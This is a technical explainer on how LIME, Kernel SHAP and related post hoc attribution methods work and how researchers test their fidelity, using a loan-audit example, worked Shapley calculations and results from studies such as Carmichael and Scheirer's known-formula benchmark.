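# Evaluating post hoc explanations: how to test LIME, SHAP and similar methods, and how they can misrepresent a model

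## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

A post hoc explainer explains the predictions of a trained machine-learning model without changing the model. The two best known are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). To explain a single prediction, both alter its inputs many times, record how the model's output changes, and use those changes to calculate one number for each input, or feature.

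Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant a home-equity credit line. The application listed income, age, existing debts, missed payments and a dozen other features, and an auditor wants to know which of them counted against the applicant. The lender keeps the model secret but gives the auditor query access, which means the auditor can submit real or invented applications and see the model's answers. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, describe an auditor in this position, who does not know what kind of model the organisation runs and sees only its final decisions, without the probabilities behind them. Fuller access might not help much. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that a person who can read every coefficient of a deep neural network still cannot follow how it reached one prediction.

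LIME and SHAP need only query access. They make altered copies of the application, called perturbations, to see how the output changes. They then give each feature a number, called an attribution, for its share in the prediction. These attributions are local, meaning that they concern one applicant. A feature that sways most of the lender's decisions may have had little to do with this refusal.

### LIME

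*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME on the premise that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. LIME fits a surrogate, a simple and usually linear model that approximates the lender's model for inputs close to the applicant's. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

LIME first represents the case in simplified form, as a string of ones and zeros. For a text, each position stands for a word and is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For an image, each position stands for a patch of similar pixels and is 1 if the patch is left alone and 0 if it is greyed out. The original case is all ones. To make a perturbation, LIME randomly chooses how many ones to keep, then which ones, and converts the result back into a text or image that the model can take as input. It runs the model on each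 perturbation and records the output. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to perturbations that are closer to the original.

In symbols, let $f$ be the lender's model, $x$ the case, $z$ a perturbation, $z'$ its string of ones and zeros, and $g$ a candidate surrogate. LIME looks for the surrogate that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

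The squared bracket is the surrogate's error on one perturbation. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the perturbation and the case grows, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it a hard limit by ruling out any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. An exact search under this limit is impractical, so LIME first picks $K$ features with the Lasso (a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero) and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

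In one of the original demonstrations of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME put much of the weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that couldn't be detected from its accuracy score.

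A loan application is a row in a table, and it is less obvious what "removing" an income would mean. By default, LIME's public software divides the range of each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training sample, as Garreau and von Luxburg describe. To make a perturbation, it picks a bin for each feature, with equal chances and independently of the other features, and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. It then records a 1 for each feature whose value falls in the same bin as the applicant's, and a 0 otherwise. The surrogate uses only these ones and zeros, so the explanation describes ranges, such as how much an income between two given figures counted towards the refusal.

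The binning has some consequences that are easy to miss. In this version the closeness weight is

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of features that have left the applicant's bin and $\nu$ is the kernel width. An income just over the bin's edge and an income ten times as high carry the same weight. Most perturbations are also a long way from the applicant. With four bins and ten features, a perturbation keeps two and a half features in place on average, and only about one in a million keeps all ten, so the word "local" in LIME's name depends heavily on the weights. And two applicants who fall into the same bins throughout get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even where the model treats them differently. An applicant who crosses one boundary may get a quite different one.

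Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and that a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. They regard this as a minimum requirement, because there is little reason to trust a method's explanation of a deep network if it cannot explain a model that people already understand.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no linear surrogate with fidelity, meaning one that matches what the model does. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit on the perturbations and showing that figure to the user. The simplified description of the input can also fail. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can show.

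### Kernel SHAP

SHAP, unlike LIME, starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who cooperated to earn it. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for this in 1953. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. SHAP is now a family of methods, some of which use the internal structure of a particular kind of model, such as an ensemble of decision trees. Kernel SHAP is the version that works on any model with only query access, and "SHAP" below refers to this version.

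Let there be $M$ features, let $S$ be some subset of them, and let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect from the model if only the features in $S$ were known. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S \text{ without } j}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in expected output when feature $j$ is added to the features already known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the fraction in front of it using orderings. If the applicant's features are revealed one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. The Shapley value of $j$ is therefore the average change in expected output when $j$ is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

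Most models cannot take an application with the income left out, so SHAP has to put something in its place. It draws on reference data, a sample of other cases that the user supplies, often from the training set (the software calls it the background data). To estimate $v(S)$, it keeps the applicant's values for the features in $S$, copies all the others from a reference case, submits the resulting hybrid to the model, and averages the outputs over $K$ reference cases:

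$$v(S)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\,r^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the applicant's own values and $r^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ for the values taken from the $k$-th reference case. The procedure picks reference cases without regard to the applicant's values, which amounts to assuming that the absent features are independent of those kept. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ without that assumption, then adopted the assumption as an approximation. Researchers disagree about whether making it is an error or the right choice.

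Whatever the model, the attributions obey a sum rule:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j = f(x)-\phi_0,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average prediction over the reference data. If the auditor sees only decisions, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the model approves 70% of the reference cases, the attributions for a refused applicant add up to −0.7. They divide the distance between this applicant's result and the usual one.

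In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Even a feature with a large coefficient therefore gets an attribution of zero if the applicant is average in it. LIME uses a different baseline. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) illustrates this with the probability that a driver will crash his car. Shapley values account for the difference between his probability and the mean over all licensed drivers, while LIME's figures relate to a mean over drivers similar to him. The two methods may therefore give different explanations of the same prediction even when both are calculated correctly.

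Lundberg and Lee also proved a uniqueness result that has considerably helped SHAP's reputation. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy the sum rule, assign zero to missing features, and never lower a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee these properties. But the theorem assumes that $v$ is already defined, so it shows how to divide the total only after someone has decided what the model's output "without" a feature is. Sarpong and Commey argue that this decision is often the most consequential one in the calculation.

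The remaining difficulty is cost. The formula runs over every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added: 1,024 for ten features, more than a billion for thirty. Kernel SHAP gets around this by a route that leads back to LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression of the kind LIME fits, provided that one drops the complexity penalty and weights each subset by

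$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

With ten features, the Shapley kernel gives a subset of one or nine features a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five about 0.0014. LIME gives the most weight to perturbations close to the case, while the Shapley kernel gives the most to those that keep almost nothing or almost everything, because these show most directly what a single feature does alone or what its absence does to the rest. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so in practice the software imposes the average prediction and the sum rule as exact constraints. Since most subsets have so little weight, Kernel SHAP can sample subsets in proportion to their weight and fit the regression to the sample. But each sampled subset needs a query for every reference case, so a thousand subsets and a hundred reference cases require 100,000 queries for one applicant, whereas LIME might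 need 5,000.

### An example worked by hand

A model with two features is small enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose features A and B are always equal in real data, with half of all cases (0,0) and half (1,1). The model outputs the value of A and ignores B, so it outputs 1 for the case to be explained, (1,1). *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example. The calculation below draws absent features independently of those kept.

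| Features kept from the case | Inputs submitted | Model's outputs | Average, $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) and (1,1) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| A | (1,0) and (1,1) | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| B | (0,1) and (1,1) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are two orders of revealing them, and each counts for half. If A comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. If it comes second, after B, it again raises it from 0.5 to 1. Its attribution is

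$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5.$$

Feature B changes nothing in either position:

$$\phi_B=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.$$

The two attributions add up to 0.5, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average prediction of 0.5, as the sum rule requires. The regression gives the same answer. Its constraints fix the constant at 0.5 and the sum of the attributions at 0.5, and with 0.5 for A and 0 for B, the surrogate reproduces all four averages exactly.

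LIME, fitted by plain least squares to all four combinations, would give A a coefficient of 1 and B a coefficient of 0. It agrees with SHAP that only A matters, but its coefficient for A is twice A's SHAP value. The coefficient measures the change in the model's output when A goes from off to on, while SHAP measures the change from the average output.

The second and third rows of the table contain the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur in real cases. The calculation needs them because a model that outputs A and a model that outputs B give identical results on (0,0) and (1,1), so an auditor could not tell which one the lender runs from any amount of real data.

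Such inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike those the model meets in use. With loan applications, a typical example is an impossible combination, such as an applicant aged 23 with thirty years of credit history. Both explainers routinely produce these combinations. By default, LIME draws each feature in tabular data separately, which ignores any relations between features. Kernel SHAP takes all the absent features from one reference case, which preserves the relations among them, but it then combines them with the applicant's remaining values without checking that they fit. The model's predictions for such applications count toward the attributions in the same way as its predictions for plausible ones, even though its training data didn't show what those predictions should be.

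### What the user has to choose

Both methods require the user to choose settings or accept the software's defaults. For LIME the main setting is the kernel width. A narrow kernel gives only a few perturbations any real weight, while a wide one makes the surrogate a rough summary of the model's behaviour over the whole range of the data. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the explanation need not shift gradually between these two, and that at certain widths a feature's coefficient can cancel out altogether. An auditor using such a width would report that the feature played no part. The public implementation also needs a training sample, which *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes is left to the user, and its default fit is ridge regression, which pulls all coefficients somewhat towards zero. Some other implementations skip the binning, so stating that an audit used LIME does not fully specify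 the procedure.

LIME draws its perturbations at random, and Kernel SHAP usually draws its feature subsets at random, so a second run on the same applicant can give somewhat different numbers. More samples reduce the difference but require more queries to the model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation, which is a reason to run LIME more than once.

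The most important choice in SHAP is the reference data, which determines what the applicant is compared with. In the two-feature example, an auditor who took all reference cases from the (1,1) half would find an average prediction of 1 and an attribution of 0 for both features. The arithmetic would be correct, because the prediction being explained would equal the average. Sarpong and Commey give another example, in which a model multiplies its two features and the case being explained is again (1,1). With (0,0) as the only reference case, each feature gets 0.5. If the reference case is (1,0) instead, the Shapley formula gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Similarly, the lender's auditor may have good reasons to compare an applicant either with all applicants or with approved applicants, but the two comparisons answer different questions. Users must also choose whether to condense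 a large reference sample into a few representative cases, as they often do because large samples make SHAP slow.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, single out the kernel width and the method of condensing the reference data as settings that affect how well the explanations match the model. They worry that in practice people adjust these settings until the explanations "look right". The best values depend on the model, which the auditor cannot see.

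### Three related explainers

The same study tested three other explainers alongside LIME and SHAP. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets one feature to a chosen value in every row of a dataset, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. The average at the applicant's own value can serve as an explanation of the decision. MAPLE, introduced in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018), trains a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the model's predictions, weights each training case by how often it lands in the same leaf of a tree as the applicant, and fits a linear surrogate to the weighted cases. SHAPR, the extension by Aas and colleagues, keeps the arithmetic of Kernel SHAP but draws values for the absent features from their estimated distribution among cases that share the applicant's known values.

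## Deciding what a correct explanation would say

An auditor who wants to check a LIME or SHAP explanation needs something to check it against. A lender can eventually check a model's predictions against whether applicants repay their loans, but no later event reveals how an opaque model reached its decision. The auditor uses an explainer because the model's reasoning is unknown, so there is no known correct explanation to compare with the explainer's output.

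Full access to the model would remove only part of the difficulty, because "important" has more than one meaning. In a linear model, for example, an exactly average income gets a SHAP value of zero, even though changing the income would change the model's score. Evaluators therefore have to decide which kind of importance an explainer should measure before evaluating it.

### Fidelity and plausibility

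An explanation has fidelity if it matches what the model does, and plausibility if it looks convincing to a person. It can have either one without the other. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier put its weight on "Posting" and "Host", which looked absurd but was correct. An explanation that named religious vocabulary instead would have looked better but hidden the classifier's reliance on those two words.

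Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, compared fifteen surveys of how researchers judge explanations. They class fidelity as a property of the explanation, and trust and satisfaction as properties of the user. They found no agreed threshold for any criterion, so a researcher can report that one explainer beats another but not that either is good enough. They also warn against relying on users' satisfaction alone. A user who fully trusts a model that is right 80% of the time will accept all its errors, however satisfying the explanations are.

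Attributions that add up to the right total are not necessarily faithful either. In the two-feature example, 0.5 for A and 0 for B satisfy the sum rule, but so does any other pair that adds up to 0.5, such as 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested explainers on models whose feature contributions were known (*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*). They found that explainers whose contributions summed closely to the model's output did not necessarily credit the right features.

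### Shares of the output or a sufficient set

SHAP gives an additive explanation, which assigns each feature a share so that the shares sum to the output. A selective explanation is the smallest set of features whose values preserve the prediction whatever values the other features take.

Suppose one lender approves applicants only if they have both a guarantor and a deposit, while another approves anyone who has either. Both lenders approve an applicant who has both. If the reference case has neither, SHAP gives the guarantor and the deposit 0.5 each for both lenders, even though their rules differ. A selective explanation would name both features for the first lender and only one for the second. However, it doesn't show how much each feature contributed, and for the second lender either feature gives an equally short explanation, with no basis for choosing between them.

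LIME falls between the two kinds because it selects $K$ features and then gives each a weight. The distinction affects scoring because Carmichael and Scheirer compare exact contributions, a standard that a purely selective explanation cannot meet. Removal scores depend mainly on whether the right features are ranked highest.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Even a perfect explanation of the lender's model describes only the model. Features with large attributions may not cause people to default, or even be associated with default in the data.

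Suppose that repayment depends on an applicant's regular income, but the recorded income includes a seasonal bonus, and another column gives the size of the bonus. A good model will subtract the bonus from the recorded income, even though the bonus itself may have no statistical association with repayment. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressors, and lists both SHAP and LIME among the methods that give them non-zero importance. That importance correctly describes the model, but it misleads a reader who takes it as evidence that borrowers' bonuses are associated with repayment.

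Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. One study read SHAP values as showing which smartphone features customers prefer. Wang and colleagues then simulated data with known relationships and checked whether the explanations recovered the direction and relative strength of each feature's effect. The results were often good on average but had a long tail of bad cases, even where the model predicted accurately. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features worsened the results most. The results also suffered because equally accurate models can rely on different features, so Wang and colleagues suggest comparing explanations across such models and treating disagreement as a warning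 sign. They recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses about the world, but not to confirm them.

### Two ways to treat an absent feature

The same division runs through SHAP itself, in the choice of what to put in place of an absent feature. The calculation by hand in the previous section drew absent features independently of those kept. The alternative is to draw them conditionally, from cases that share the values kept:

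$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

In the example, A and B are always equal, the model outputs A, and the case is (1,1). Once we know that B is 1, A must be 1 too, which changes one row of the table.

| Features kept | Real cases that match | $v(S)$, conditional | $v(S)$, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) and (1,1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1,1) | 1 | 0.5 |
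| A and B | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

Whichever feature comes first now raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25,\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25.$$

The independent treatment gave 0.5 and 0. Both pairs satisfy the sum rule and are correct Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two treatments agree only when the features are independent of one another.

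The independent treatment is true to the model. Changing B alone never changes the output, so an auditor who wants to know what the lender's software does with its inputs would want B to get zero. But the result depends on off-distribution inputs, here (1,0) and (0,1). The conditional treatment avoids them and is true to the data, so it gives the same explanation for a model that outputs A and one that outputs B. However, it credits a feature that the model ignores, and it requires someone to estimate how the features depend on one another, which is a separate modelling problem and can go wrong.

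Whether it is a fault to credit a feature the model ignores depends on the purpose of the audit. Suppose a lender's model uses only postcode, and ethnic group tracks postcode exactly. Ethnicity gets no credit for the decision under the independent treatment and half the credit under the conditional treatment. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over this indirect influence. Adler and colleagues want an explanation to reveal it, while Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature the model doesn't use. An auditor looking for discrimination by proxy may want the conditional figure, but couldn't cite it as proof that the lender's model takes ethnicity as an input.

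*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes from two applications that neither treatment is right in general and that the choice depends on the purpose. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the conditional version as preferable for research into gene expression in a blood cancer, because it identified more of the true underlying variables. That seems right to the extent that the researcher is using the model only to study the disease. Anyone comparing explainers has to choose between the treatments first, because a test that takes 0.5 and 0 as the right answer will give SHAPR, the conditional variant, a lower score for computing a different quantity.

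### How often explainers disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The data scientists cared about which features came top, in what order, and with what sign. They did not count different numbers as a conflict, since nearly all of them thought LIME and SHAP values were not comparable.

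Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top $k$ features of two explanations. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of these features that the two explanations share, and the three stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations rank a set of features the user chooses. One uses the standard rank correlation, and the other is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

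Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which use the model's internals to compute the slope of its output with respect to each feature. When each method listed 11 words for a news classifier, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the words the same rank. On COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Simple feature agreement looked better there, but any two lists of five features chosen from seven must share at least three. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs cut into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Sampling noise is unlikely to have caused the conflicts, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably.

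Methods disagree partly because they define "important" differently. On tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over nearby points. Gradient × Input, which multiplies the slope by the feature's value, agreed with Integrated Gradients, which multiplies slopes by the distance from a reference input. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how fast the output changes and the second measures contributions, so their disagreement alone does not show that either is wrong.

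Practitioners had few good grounds for choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people from universities and industry, and asked which explanation they would rely on where the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of its disagreements and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, which is a preference for plausibility. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and only two proposed measuring fidelity.

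*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explainers agree about them. This may spare users some confusion, but it requires changing the model, and two explainers that agree can both be wrong. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for example, both query the model with off-distribution inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct than agreement between methods with different weaknesses.

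### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may want to know whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, attributions may be no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

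The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method obeys the sum rule. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP with independently drawn features satisfies both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients. Conditional SHAP violates linearity in the two-feature example, where B gets 0.25 even though its own function is zero everywhere.

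There are also two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the case, and some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes models with the local behaviour in question and simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption.

Now suppose a user looks at the attribution and decides between two local behaviours, say "rising" and "falling". Let the sensitivity be the probability of detecting a falling model and the specificity the probability of recognising a rising one, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. Then, whatever rule the user applies to the attribution,

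$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 and 0.5, which already reaches the limit.

A model whose only feature is income is enough to see why. The sum rule forces income's attribution to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. If the applicant scores 0.6 and the reference cases average 0.5, income gets +0.1 whether the model's curve is rising, falling or flat at the applicant's income. Whatever the curve does near that income, the rest of it can be drawn so that the average is 0.5. The full proof extends this argument to many features.

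A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, nor does a zero imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a clinical-trial study whose authors took Shapley values near zero to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem means that near-zero values do not guarantee this conclusion, though it may still be true.

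The theorem is about what a user can infer from an attribution method's output. It does not show that SHAP miscalculates each feature's share of the distance from the average. Some summaries make the theorem broader than it is. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's conditions. The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, and it does not rule out using plain gradients for very small changes. It also does not cover LIME, because LIME isn't complete, but that does not make LIME reliable.

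The theorem also concerns the worst case. Attributions might be more accurate on real models, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. For a simple family of one-feature curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random, they prove that under mild conditions the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the curves. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and found the true answers by shifting features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. This version of LIME drew its perturbations from a bell curve centred on the case, so its results may not apply to the default software, which uses bins.

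The remedy they propose is to ask the model directly. To find out whether one feature matters locally, submit $n$ copies of the case with that feature changed at random. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, the test raises no false alarms and detects an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

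With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries are enough for 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features changed together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features, which is still fewer than a large Kernel SHAP run uses. But the guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the output can change. An auditor who sees only approvals and refusals has no such limit, because the output jumps from 0 to 1.

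*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead of individual ones. Its method builds these groups into a new neural network, so it does not help an auditor examining a lender's existing model.

### Evaluation with and without users

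If no single definition of a correct explanation serves every purpose, researchers can instead test whether explanations help people. They commonly follow Doshi-Velez and Kim, who in 2017 divided evaluations into three kinds. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real task. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as guessing the model's output on a new case after seeing explanations of other cases. Functionally grounded evaluation computes a score without involving people.

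Few studies in this literature test real users on real tasks. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) recruited three professional fraud analysts who reviewed payments for an online retailer. The analysts judged 1,300 past transactions, half of them fraudulent, all from the range where the retailer's model was uncertain. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation listing six features. The explanations came from LIME, a version of SHAP for decision trees, or TreeInterpreter, another method for trees. All had the same format.

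| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | False alarms | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

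The analysts were most accurate with no help from the model. Seeing the model's score made them faster but lowered their accuracy to about the level of guessing, and the explanations seemed to restore some of it. Only the drop caused by the score was statistically significant, at a lenient 90% confidence level ($p=0.08$). The study had three analysts and a fixed order of stages, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the differences. It is better evidence that explanations can fail to help than that any of these explainers is superior.

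Even a large, clear benefit would not have shown that the explanations were faithful to the model. An explanation might help by pointing an analyst to a suspicious delivery address that the model had ignored, or simply by making him look twice. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction might persuade him to accept the error. The study had no group that saw random explanations, so it could not separate these possibilities. Its results are also evidence against treating usefulness as fidelity. LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5% of their listed features in common, and LIME and SHAP 41.0%, yet the analysts' accuracy did not differ significantly between explainers.

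Fidelity therefore has to be measured without users, which again requires a correct explanation to compare against. Carmichael and Scheirer distinguish three ways to get one. People can mark the features that ought to matter, but this measures plausibility rather than fidelity. Researchers can construct data in which only certain features are informative, although a model trained on the data may still have learned something else. They can also explain a model whose formula they know and derive each feature's correct contribution from the formula.

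## Testing an explainer on models whose answer is known

In 2021, Carmichael and Scheirer published a test based on models with known formulas, and they revised it in 2022 and 2023. The lender's auditor couldn't run it on the lender's model because that model's formula is secret. But the auditor could train a stand-in model on similar data and see how well an explainer does on it.

### From a formula to a score

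The test needs a model whose output is a sum of effects, each depending on one feature or on several that interact:

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j})=\sum_{j=1}^{m} C_j.$$

Here $D_j$ is the set of features in effect $j$, and $C_j$ is the amount that effect contributes to the prediction. Suppose the stand-in model adds an effect of income to a joint effect of debts and missed payments. For one applicant, income contributes +2 and the joint effect contributes −6. These two numbers are the correct explanation. The evaluator then runs the explainer, which can only query the model.

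The evaluator must convert the explainer's outputs before comparing them with the true contributions. In this test, LIME standardises the data and returns the slopes of its surrogate model, so the evaluator divides each slope by the feature's standard deviation and multiplies it by the applicant's value for that feature. SHAP values are relative to the average prediction, so the evaluator adds each feature's average true contribution over the reference data to its SHAP value.

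Suppose the converted numbers are +2 for income, −3.5 for debts and −1.5 for missed payments. The explainer has given three numbers for a model with two effects. Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm for this problem, MatchEffects, links each true effect to every explained effect that shares a feature with it. Effects that are connected by such links form a group, and the evaluator compares the totals within each group. (If the two sides of a group list exactly the same effects, the evaluator compares them one by one.) With income as feature 1, debts as 2 and missed payments as 3, there are two groups:

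| Group | True effects | Explained effects | True total | Explained total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | {1} | {1} | +2 | +2 |
| Debts and missed payments | {2,3} | {2}, {3} | −6 | −5 |

Two distances then measure the error. The Euclidean distance between the lists (2, −6) and (2, −5) is 1. The cosine distance is

$$1-\frac{C\cdot\hat C}{\lVert C\rVert\,\lVert \hat C\rVert},$$

where $C$ is the list of true totals and $\hat C$ the list of explained ones. It is 0 if the lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. In the example it is about 0.002. Cosine distance ignores scale, so an explanation that doubled every contribution would still score a perfect 0, while its Euclidean distance would be large.

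Neither distance depends on how the explainer divides an interaction among its features. An explanation with −9 for debts and +4 for missed payments would get the same score as the one above, although it implies that missing payments helped the applicant.

Grouping also creates a loophole. An explainer could assign the whole output to a single effect containing all the features. MatchEffects would put everything in one group, the totals would agree, and the error would be zero. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a second figure, the mean-average intersection-over-union (MaIoU), which measures how finely the two sides match. For each linked pair of effects, the evaluator divides the number of features they share by the number that appear in either. The evaluator averages these ratios within each group and then across groups. In the example, the income pair scores 1, and the two pairs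 in the other group score ½ each:

$$\mathrm{MaIoU}=\tfrac12\Bigl[1+\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr]=0.75.$$

The all-in-one explanation would score only 0.5, the average of ⅓ and ⅔. The model can create the same loophole. Most deep networks mix all their features, which in effect makes them one large interaction. With ten features the MaIoU would be 0.1, and any explainer that obeys the sum rule would show no error. The distances therefore mean little unless the MaIoU is reasonably high, and even a high MaIoU doesn't show that the contributions are right.

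### Results on random formulas

For their first experiment, Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas at random from operations such as squares, logarithms, products and maxima. The formulas had between 2 and 1,024 features, up to 95% of which had no effect on the output, and some had interactions of two or three features. The researchers drew each feature's values independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, and discarded 16 formulas that did not produce real numbers.

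Many of the explainers could not explain every model. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the models, PDP for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. MAPLE and SHAPR ran out of time or memory. Both exceeded a two-week limit, while LIME took about 6 hours in total and SHAP about 18. LIME, PDP and SHAP failed mostly because they gave the model perturbed inputs for which its formula was undefined, such as one that required the logarithm of a negative number. A lender's model would probably return a score for any number, so this failure would not occur in an audit, but it shows how often these explainers query a model outside the range where it makes sense.

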